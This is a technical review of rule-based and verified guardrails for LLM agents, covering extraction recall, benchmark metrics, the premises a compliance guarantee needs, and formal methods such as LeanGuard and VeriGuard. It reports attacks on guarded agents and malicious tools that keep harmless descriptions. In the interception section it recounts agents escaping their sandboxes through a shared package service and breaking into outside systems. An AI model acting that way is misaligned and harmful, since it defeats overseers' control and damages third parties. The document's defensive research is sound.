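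The precision figures for AgentHarm support the same conclusion. If half the cases are unsafe, ShieldAgent's published accuracy of 86.9% and false positive rate of 3.9% imply a recall of 77.7% on unsafe cases. Precision is then 77.7 / (77.7 + 3.9), or 95.2%, which matches the figure in the QuadSentinel paper. The same calculation for GuardAgent gives 93.7%, which also matches.

The guardrails were tested under different conditions. On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel guarded Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, while the rows for ShieldAgent and GuardAgent list only a language model. On ST-WebAgentBench, Yang and colleagues evaluated a subset of tasks by hand. A 2.5-point lead between different sets of runs is weak evidence that one guardrail is better.

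ShieldAgent's paper contains no overhead figures for AgentHarm. Yang and colleagues report that QuadSentinel added 33% to the agent's running time, compared with 62% for ShieldAgent and 124% for GuardAgent.

### Measuring extraction itself

None of the results so far measures extraction recall. The defect counts from NOMOS don't either, because they cover only rules that the model wrote. Three other studies come closer to measuring it, and each defines a correct extraction differently.

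*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for rules that stop an agent, or ask the user, when certain conditions hold. In one experiment, OpenAI's o1 model wrote such rules for a household robot arm. The paper reports a "precision" of 95.56% and a "recall" of 70.96%, but both names are confusing. It describes the 95.56% as the share of risky tasks that the rules stopped (215 of the 225 tasks in the test set), which makes it unsafe-case recall.

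The 70.96% comes from a test that also included safe versions of the tasks. The paper attributes it partly to missed dangers, but the rules can't have caught both 96% and 71% of the risky tasks. The numbers would fit if the labels for precision and recall were swapped. If 215 of 303 alarms were right, precision would be 70.96%, and the other 88 alarms would have stopped harmless tasks. That is plausible, since one generated rule banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

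Neither figure shows whether o1 can find the requirements in a document, because the researchers summarised the dataset's dangers by hand in ten short guidelines before o1 produced its ten rules. The experiment does show that a set of rules can include one for every guideline and still miss cases. A rule about lighted candles did not check whether the robot was holding one, and another did not treat heating a kettle filled with wine as unsafe. In a separate test on computer code, the generated rules stopped 87.26% of risky programs. Some rules failed because they protected only the system files named in the examples.

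Datla and colleagues started from whole documents. Human annotators marked the passages that contain at least one rule, and the researchers measured *coverage*, the share of these passages for which their system produced a rule.

| Document | Passages with rules | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 20 | 55% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 33 | 71% |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 71 | 75% |
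| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 43 | 76% |

This is the closest measure of extraction recall in these studies, but it overstates recall in two ways. First, a passage with four requirements counts as covered even if the system extracts only one of them. Second, a rule matches a passage if it has the right passage identifier or citation, even if the rule's content is wrong, so ShieldAgent's reversed formula would count as a match if it cited the right sentence.

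Datla and colleagues measured content separately, by comparing fields such as the actor, conditions and requirement with the annotators' versions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was between 0.24 and 0.30. Even the GPT-5-mini version that covered 94% of the passages scored only 0.56 on the text of its requirements, so high coverage doesn't mean that the system reproduced what the annotators wrote.

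The annotators did not always agree with each other either. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.83 for whether a passage contains a rule but only 0.64 for the hazard the rule addresses. Agreement on who has to follow the rule was 0.63 on a similar scale. Because annotators can describe the same rule differently, a low similarity score may reflect a difference in wording rather than an error by the system.

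*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* shows how large this effect can be. Its system translated 714 policy sentences from four public datasets, and 44.5% of the results were identical to the annotator's version. When the researchers compared each result with the original sentence instead, they judged 95.7% to be faithful. Many of the mismatches were differences in convention, such as whether a resource was named *appointment_detail* or *appointment_details*. Two annotators' agreement on the type of rule alone had a kappa of 0.84.

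The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On 54 sentences about a conference management system, the new system matched the annotator's version 29.6% of the time, but all 54 of its translations were faithful. A simpler method was given the correct rule type for each sentence and had learned the annotator's habits from the examples in its prompt. It matched 74.1% of the time, but only 79.6% of its translations were faithful.

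Faithfulness is the better measure, but the 95.7% figure needs qualification. The researchers marked the translations themselves with help from a language model, though without seeing which system had produced each one. They also accepted "minor problems", such as a name that is too general, which may not be minor in access control. If a sentence lets someone see a patient's medical identifier but the rule names the patient's record, the rule opens the whole record. Of the translations, 77.0% had no problems. The system also received only sentences already known to contain policy. For a whole document, one would have to multiply the system's faithfulness by the share of requirements that an earlier step finds.

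The study also tested back-translation, in which a fixed template turns each extracted rule into an English sentence and a language model compares that sentence with its source. Back-translation and a few simple automatic checks flagged 75 of the 714 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 unfaithful translations. Three of the five unfaithful translations they missed had lost a condition.

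### Newer benchmarks of policy violations

Several benchmarks published in 2026 show how much a recall figure depends on the unit of counting, the labels and the evidence available. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyGym, a dataset whose test sets contain 1,374 episodes, half of them with violations. In every violating episode, the agent uses a permitted tool but breaks a condition, for example by transferring more money than the limit allows. A guardrail therefore can't detect these violations by learning which tools are forbidden. In a blind review of 100 episodes, the reviewer's labels matched the official ones 98% of the time.

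The guard model in this study can respond to a call with "pass", "monitor", "verify", "modify" or "block". Recall counts the last three as detections, but only "block" stops the call. On the larger test set, the untrained model detected 96.7% of violating calls, yet 19.6% of the attacks succeeded because it often responded with "verify" instead of "block". After training, recall was almost unchanged at 96.8%, but only 8.2% of the attacks succeeded. The share of harmless episodes with a blocked call rose from 3.6% to 7.5%.

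Run length matters too, because each additional call gives a guardrail another chance to wrongly interrupt a compliant run. Shang and colleagues also tested their guard on VIOLA, a 2026 benchmark of violations by teams of agents, in which each run has about 15 calls. The guard let a violation through in 18 of 96 violating runs and blocked at least one call in 12 of the 18 compliant runs. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 5% of compliant calls, independently of one another, it will interrupt 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%, of compliant runs of that length. The rate measured on VIOLA's compliant runs is imprecise because there were only 18 of them.

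A guardrail may also miss a violation because the deciding fact is not in its input. *PolicyGuardBench*, from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), contains about 60,000 pairs of policies and web-agent runs, and some of its tests show only the beginning of a run. The untrained model from the PolicyGym study missed 9.9% of violations on the full benchmark, but only 0.4% on cases that Shang and colleagues judged, after the fact, to contain enough information for a decision. Despite this later selection, the gap suggests that most misses came from missing evidence or doubtful labels rather than poor reasoning.

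Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, found a similar limit for checks written as ordinary code. In their scheme, an agent's provider deposits money to back promises about the agent's behavior, and a program examines the recorded tool calls when a user reports a violation. The researchers relabelled 388 runs from two benchmarks for compliance with the policy, because the original checks covered only some of the obligations, and also used a third benchmark. The program found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that had any. When the agent software recorded permissions and other relevant facts as structured data, this rose to 79.8%, and the false positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. Violations that the program could not see counted as misses.

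The labels themselves can be wrong. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, wrote test cases in which an action looks harmless because the agent can't see the fact that makes it a violation. They labelled each case, then reviewed all 600 runs that five models produced from the cases and changed 32 labels (5.3%). A case designed to provoke a violation doesn't always produce one, which is a good reason to review every run, as the annotators of ShieldAgent-Bench did.

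Automatic labels need checking as well. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) labels 300 customer-service runs separately for each policy, with two independently written programs. A further reimplementation showed that the original program had paired some completed actions with the results of other calls. The study also excluded two of its four more complex policies because their wording was ambiguous. Excluding them makes the labels more reliable, but the resulting recall doesn't cover ambiguous requirements, which are often the hardest to extract. In the telecom study, a second program agreed with the first on all 9,120 combinations of run and rule, but *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* points out that both used the same interpretation of the rules, so their agreement tests only the code.

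Rule difficulty also affects recall. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested 15 models on conversations and found the models especially unreliable when rules depended on one another or when a policy defined new concepts. Evaluating each rule separately improved the results.

A benchmark can also leave much of a policy untested. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) proposes measuring the share of a policy's items that a benchmark's tasks test. A language model reads the policy with its items numbered, a task's description and the relevant database entries, then lists the items that the task violates. The numbered items come from the policy document rather than a guardrail's rules, so they include items for which the guardrail has no rule. Applied to ShieldAgent-Bench, the same method could show which parts of the GitLab handbook the 90.1% covers.

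## What separates accurate rules from a guarantee of compliance

A benchmark score describes the runs in the benchmark. A guarantee has to hold for every action an agent might attempt, including actions nobody has tested, so it needs an argument whose premises people can check. For a guardrail that works from extracted rules, there are five:

1. *Coverage*: every requirement in the policy has a rule.
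2. *Strictness*: each rule is at least as strict as its requirement, so any action that breaks the requirement also breaks the rule.
3. *True facts*: the guardrail has the right value for every predicate at the moment the action runs.
4. *Interception*: every action that could break a requirement reaches the guardrail before it runs.
5. *Blocking*: the guardrail stops every action that breaks a rule.

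Together, these conditions imply that no violating action runs. A violating action breaks some requirement. By coverage, that requirement has a rule, and by strictness, the action breaks that rule too. With true facts, the guardrail detects the broken rule, and with interception, it does so before the action runs. Blocking then stops the action.

The argument requires no assumptions about the agent, so it applies equally to a careless agent and to one that an attacker has hijacked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends designing for such agents by treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security in the system around it. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent is useful, since rules that forbid every action would satisfy all five premises. It also doesn't cover what the agent fails to do.

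### How each premise can fail

If any one premise fails, a violation can get through even when the other four hold.

Accurate rules may not cover every harmful action. If the rule set contains only GitLab's deletion rule, an agent can email a confidential file to a competitor without breaking any rule. Rules about combinations of actions are especially easy to leave out. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026), which describes a system that authorises tool calls with logical rules, gives the example of reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside service, where either step may be fine by itself. The system classified all 20 test scenarios correctly with the full rule set, but did much worse without the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's effects match its description.

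An extracted rule can be less strict than the policy it came from. If the handbook protects all confidential files but the rule protects only those labelled "secret", an agent can delete an unlabelled customer list without breaking the rule. Loading a correct rule into the software that enforces it can also make it too lax. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* loaded its rules into the Policy Machine, a program from the US standards institute NIST that decides access requests. The program cannot check conditions, so the basic export made every conditional permission unconditional, and 98 of 715 permissions gave more access than the policy stated.

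Even accurate rules can't guarantee compliance if the guardrail applies them to false facts. It will allow a forbidden deletion if it mistakes a colleague's remark for the owner's permission, or if the owner withdraws permission between the check and the deletion. A tool may also behave differently from its description. Ravindran and Deochake made malicious versions of eight tools that kept the original descriptions and visible functions. In a test on these and eight harmless tools, their rules classified at most 88% of the tools correctly.

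*Interception.* An agent that cannot use the delete tool may be able to run a shell script that deletes the file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a serious case from OpenAI's internal training and evaluations, in which some of the models' safeguards were off and no outside attacker was directing the agents. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but they shared a service for downloading software packages, which they used to communicate with one another and send requests to the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

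A guardrail can detect a violation without preventing it. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared several responses to violations. When the guardrail told the agent which policy it had violated and asked for a new plan, but did not stop the action, 11.9% of attacks succeeded on average. When it also halted the offending tool call, almost no attacks succeeded.

### Three guardrails tested against the premises

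The table applies the premises to ShieldAgent, to the deterministic gate NOMOS, and to the worst-case method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues.

| Premise | ShieldAgent (weighted rules) | NOMOS (deterministic gate) | Worst-case probability bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Not established | Not established | Assumed |
| Strictness | Not established | Not established, though checks catch some bad rules | Assumed |
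| True facts | Depends on language models | Plausible for facts in a database, less so for consent given in conversation | Replaced by a range of probabilities for each fact |
| Interception | Depends on the deployment | Depends on the deployment | Assumed |
| Blocking | Fails if other rules outweigh a prohibition or the tolerance covers it | Holds by design | Replaced by blocking whenever the bound exceeds a threshold |

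Chen and colleagues gave up the blocking premise on purpose, to avoid false alarms, though absolute weights for the prohibitions would restore it.

A gate guarantees little beyond blocking. Yu and colleagues checked that their 15 compiled rules can work, but did not check whether the rules cover the airline and retail policies.

The worst-case method of Solko-Breslin and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee. It only keeps the risk of each allowed action within a threshold, and only if its inputs are right. Small risks add up over many actions. With a 1% threshold, the guardrail may allow 100 actions that each carry a 1% risk, and these would lead to one violation on average.

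*Hallucination as Exploit* develops a probabilistic version of the whole argument, for agents that work with images and text. In *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), the gate ignores the model's own claims and accepts only certificates, which are records of evidence for particular predicates. The probability that an unsupported claim gets an action allowed is at most

P(missing predicate) + P(bypass) + the sum of P(false certificate) over the unsupported predicates

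Suppose there is a 2% chance that the gate's list lacks a predicate that matters, a 1% chance of a bypass, and a 3% chance of a false certificate for each of two predicates. The chance of at least one of these failures is at most 2% + 1% + 3% + 3% = 9%, even if the failures are related. The chance of a missing predicate is the hardest to estimate, because measuring how often lists are incomplete requires a complete list for comparison.

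Dantas and colleagues recommend stating safety requirements for agents as probability limits from the start, for example "the probability of accessing data without prior authentication is less than 0.01". People could test whether an agent meets such a limit, but an organisation would have to accept that some violations will happen.

### What LeanGuard and VeriGuard prove

Some newer guardrails come with a mathematical proof. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote 45 rules in Lean for the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench. A language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. LeanGuard allows a tool call only if four conditions hold:

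- At least one rule permits this kind of call.
- Every requirement that applies is met.
- No prohibition applies.
- No part of the check has failed because of missing or malformed data.

The last condition closes a common loophole. Suppose a rule allows a cancellation if the flight has not departed, and the departure status is missing. A program that treats missing values as false would allow the cancellation, but LeanGuard blocks it.

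Sankar and colleagues gave the rules a separate definition in temporal logic and proved that every call the program allows satisfies that definition. The proof covers every possible history, so it rules out mistakes in the code that evaluates the rules. Because the system runs only allowed calls, a call that violates the definition never runs. The researchers state that this guarantee assumes people wrote the rules correctly, the facts from the database are accurate, and every consequential call passes through the monitor. The proof also does not cover the step that turns a customer's words into a record of consent.

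Without a guardrail, the agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid. With LeanGuard they made none, as the theorem predicts. But this count uses the Lean rules as its standard, so it cannot reveal a missing or lax rule. Sankar and colleagues therefore also had a language model judge the runs against the original prose policy. It found violations in 9.7% of runs without a guardrail and in 6.5% of runs (88 runs) with LeanGuard and feedback to the agent. An audit of those 88 runs found mistakes by the judge, but also requirements that the Lean rules left out and customer confirmations that the system had recorded wrongly.

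In a second test, attackers tried to make agents do harm. Direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without a guardrail and 5.9% with LeanGuard. Much of that protection came from preventing the agents from changing any data, which also reduced success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. LeanGuard doesn't check an agent's replies, because they aren't tool calls. In the customer-service and travel settings, attacks whose harm lay in the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of runs, compared with 41.0% without a guardrail.

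VeriGuard's proof covers a program that checks the agent's actions. A language model writes this program in Python, along with the conditions it must meet. Miculicich and colleagues express the relation between them as a *Hoare triple*:

{precondition} program {postcondition}

The triple means that if the precondition is true when the program starts, the program finishes and the postcondition is true at the end. For a ban on emailing outsiders, the precondition might be that the program receives a list of addresses, and the postcondition might be that the program answers "deny" if any address is outside the company. An automatic verifier called Nagini then tries to prove the triple.

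As with Bhat and colleagues' Lean verifiers, the proof doesn't show that the conditions match the policy, so the user must validate them. A language model also extracts the program's inputs from the agent's text at run time, and it can make mistakes. In an example from the published prompt, the text describes an email to two recipients, one identified by address and the other only by name, yet the sample output contains an address for both. If the model guessed the second address, the verified program checks that guess, and the real recipient could be outside the company.

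On a benchmark of rules for web agents, VeriGuard had a recall of 100% with one language model and 99% with two others, so some violations got past a verified program. In tests with attacks, VeriGuard reduced the success rate to 0%, but so did a language model that judged each action. In VeriGuard's ablation, the rate had also reached 0% before the researchers added the verification step. These experiments therefore don't show that the proof itself prevented any attack. Agents did complete more tasks under VeriGuard than under the judge (63.3% versus 40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash).

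### Why high recall is not a guarantee

The following calculations combine figures from different systems and are only illustrations. Suppose the extracted rules capture 71% of a policy's requirements, the coverage Datla and colleagues measured for the NIST framework. Suppose also that the rest of the guardrail would catch 90% of breaches if every requirement had a rule, which is close to ShieldAgent's rule recall.

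If agents break all requirements equally often, and missing rules and guardrail errors are independent, the system catches 0.71 × 0.90, or 64%, of breaches. In the worst case, the 10% of breaches that the guardrail would miss all concern requirements that have rules, so the system catches 71% − 10%, or 61%.

Even 61% depends on agents breaking all requirements equally often. If they break only the requirements that have no rule, the system catches nothing.

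A guardrail with high recall can also be unlikely to stop every breach in a long series. If it has a 90% chance of catching each breach, independently of the others, it has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of catching 20 out of 20 breaches.

| Chance of catching one breach | Chance of stopping all 20 | Chance of stopping all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 37% |

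To have a 99% chance of stopping all 20 breaches, the guardrail must catch each one with a probability of about 99.95%. If the breaches are not independent, a guardrail with 90% recall could have anywhere from a 0% to a 90% chance of stopping all 20. The chance is 90% if it always catches either all of them or none, and 0% if it always misses at least one.

A guardrail's average recall on a test set can overstate how well it stops an attacker, because the average depends on which breaches the set contains. Suppose a guardrail catches every breach except those hidden in scanned images, which make up 10% of the breaches in the test set. Its recall is 90%, but an attacker who discovers the gap will use scanned images every time, and recall will fall to zero. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites evidence that persistent attackers have repeatedly evaded defences that depend on a model's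 judgment. The OpenAI case shows that an agent can also find a gap by itself while pursuing its task.

A guarantee based on the five premises doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every action no matter who chooses it. But an attacker can still look for a case where a premise is false, so narrow premises that people can check, such as "every payment goes through this one program", are more useful than a long list that nobody has examined.

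### Duties to act

Blocking can prevent an action but cannot make one happen. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) summarises a general version of this limit, which the computer scientist Schneider proved in 2000. A monitor that can only stop a run enforces exactly the *safety properties*. These are requirements that something bad never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite point in the run.

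If the policy sets no deadline, an agent never reaches a point where it has definitely broken the rule "Tell the owner after deleting a file", because it could still send the notice however long it has waited. Logicians call a requirement a *liveness property* if every finite sequence of events can still continue in a way that satisfies it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must rescue people who fall into the water. The people cannot climb out but do not drown either, so the robot can always postpone the rescue without having definitely failed.

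Adding a deadline fixes when a rule is broken but doesn't let a guardrail prevent the violation. If the agent must notify the owner within 24 hours and doesn't, the violation happens when the time runs out, and the guardrail has no action to block.

Designers can work around this by turning part of the duty into a ban, such as "do not delete another file until the owner of the last one knows". They can also refuse to let the agent mark its task as finished while a notice is outstanding, although the agent may still crash or stop before sending it. A third option is for the guardrail to send the notice itself, which is easy for a standard notice but not for a medical explanation suited to a particular patient. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* mentions a 2005 result by Ligatti and colleagues that monitors able to suppress and insert actions can enforce strictly more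 policies than monitors that only stop a run.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks duties before the run starts. The agent first writes a plan with branches for different situations, and a verifier tests whether every path to a successful end satisfies the policy. One of the paper's rules requires an agent that writes a file to read it back. An ordinary guardrail cannot force the agent to read the file, but the verifier can reject a plan that omits this step. A monitor then checks each call during the run and looks for unmet duties at the end.

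In 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria's agents broke none of the formal rules. In an airline test, verifying the plans alone reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another, because agents can depart from their plans. The complete system, which includes a monitor, had no violations. He et al. also checked the policies clause by clause for missing rules, and while auditing the results they corrected wrong rules and added missing ones. The absence of violations therefore applies to the corrected rules, and it still depends on the tools behaving as described.

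An organisation can at least keep a record of duties that no guardrail can enforce. The Policy Machine does not check whether anyone carries out a duty, but the translation system in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* keeps duties separate so that an auditor can review them later.

### How much of a policy a program can enforce

Other requirements depend on a judgment that observable facts can't settle. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, published in April 2026, measured how common they are. The researchers assessed whether ordinary program code could enforce each requirement in three policies for specialised agents. They excluded sentences that only give information or that nothing the agent does could fulfil.

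| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (voice assistant in a car) | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| **Total** | **126** | **93 (74%)** |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 need only simple checks, such as comparing the customer's identity with the name on a ticket before cancelling it. The other five need temporal logic or a way to track where information came from. This suggests that many organisations could enforce much of a policy without elaborate logic.

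However, the 74% comes from unusually suitable policies. The researchers first reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent safety and security and found that 61% gave no safety requirements and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe". They took the τ²-bench and CAR-bench policies from the few with precise rules. Language models wrote the medical policy, so it may not resemble what a hospital would write. Without that policy, the share is 59 of 69 requirements, or 86%. The percentages also count every requirement equally, so they don't show what share of the harm the code could prevent.

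The unenforceable requirements were of four kinds:

- Some concern manner, such as remaining neutral when discussing a patient.
- Some forbid the agent to invent information.
- Some prescribe a procedure, such as asking for the customer's details before those of the trip.
- Some need common sense, such as deciding whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

Designers can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can enforce. For the compensation rule, the researchers suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This check is precise, but it also blocks the tools when a customer writes "I would like compensation", and it doesn't stop the agent from offering money in conversation.

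A further study tried to close such gaps by writing more rules. Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, started with a guardrail of 170 rules that match patterns in commands, database queries and other actions. On 189 realistic actions from a new collection, it gave the right verdict 48% of the time. Yang then wrote additional rules for cloud systems, using separate examples of the same kinds of threat, and accuracy rose to 56%. The improvement came entirely from threats with recognisable wording. In three categories where the verdict depends mostly on intent, the extra rules made no difference:

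| Category | Original rules | With extra rules | Language model (Claude Opus 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 29% | 29% | 86% |
| System monitoring | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Software packages | 50% | 50% | 80% |

Yang uses pairs of actions that look the same to explain why accurate rules don't guarantee compliance. An engineer may read a stored password to repair a service, and a thief may use the same command to steal it. A rule that checks only the command can't allow one and block the other.

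That argument is correct, but it also applies to a language model that sees only the command. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who asked for the password and where it goes next. A rule can use that information too, if the guardrail records it. Yang's experiment therefore shows the limits of matching patterns in text, but not that rules about the history of a run would fail in the same way.

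### Agreement on every authorisation decision

Coverage and strictness both depend on how the rules compare with the policy text, so a guarantee needs a standard for that comparison. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes mutual entailment, which means that the text and the rules agree in every reachable state.

Accurate rules forbid every action the text forbids and allow every action the text allows. Coverage and strictness together achieve the first condition, which is all a safety guarantee needs. The second keeps the agent useful. Acar and Goldweber make the same distinction for single formulas when they separate sufficient translations from necessary ones.

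The paper lists three open problems with applying the criterion. *Grounding* comes first because someone must define which data is sensitive before rules about "sensitive data" can match the text. *Checkability* is a problem because any automatic comparison of the rules with ambiguous prose is uncertain, even when the predicates have fixed meanings. Restricting how people write policies might make the comparison more reliable. *Synthesis* means building a translator with a limit on how far its rules can depart from the text, one that can also update the rules as the agent's task changes.

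The number of states is another obstacle. A person can check the eight worlds of the GitLab deletion rule by hand, but there is no such list of states to check for an agent that can combine tools and visit any website.

In practice, one can test whether the rules and the text agree on a sample of decisions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compares FORGE's Datalog policy with a language model's reading of the prose, using decisions from recorded runs. The paper describes this as a test of consistency with the model's interpretation, which could be wrong. A sample also has the same weakness as recall. If the text and the rules agree on 300 randomly chosen decisions, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 1% of similar decisions, but an attacker would look for that 1%.

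### The case for soft checks

People who favour checks by language models can accept all of this and still object to building safety around exact rules. They argue that most harm may come from violations of requirements nobody can state exactly, and that catching many of these violations could prevent more harm than completely ruling out a few others.

Suppose an agent would otherwise take 100 equally harmful actions, of which 30 break exact rules and 70 break vague ones. A check that enforces the exact rules perfectly would stop 30. A language model that recognises and blocks 80% of each kind would stop 80, but it could not guarantee stopping any particular action.

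Yang's results support this argument. On the 189 new actions, the original rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous ones, while three strong language models missed between 1.1% and 4.6%. These percentages are consistent with 87 dangerous actions, of which the rules missed 46 and the models missed between one and four. The models also flagged fewer harmless actions, between 0% and 6.9% compared with 22.4% for the rules. Better models help even without a separate check. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of τ²-bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%.

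But these are averages, and the argument depends on the harms being roughly equal. If one of the 30 actions would publish an entire patient database, a one-in-five chance of missing it may be unacceptable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also warns that attackers can defeat both an agent and the model guarding it by combining separate attacks on each.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* recommends using language models for the requirements that code cannot enforce. In the example, a gate that stops all 30 exact violations and a language model that stops 80% of the other 70 would together prevent 86 harmful actions.

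The guarantee for the exact rules holds only if the language model can block more actions but never unblock any. Extra blocks cannot make a forbidden action run. For familiar kinds of actions, Yang's system only lets the model make a verdict stricter. In a test on 630 such actions, the share of dangerous ones that the system missed fell from 6.1% to 0.9%, with no increase in false alarms. For unfamiliar actions, Yang lets the model decide and treats the rules as advice, because the rules performed so badly on them. This improves average performance, but the model can then allow an action that a rule forbids. To get both the better average and the guarantee, an organisation could let the model overrule the unreliable patterns but not a short list of prohibitions.
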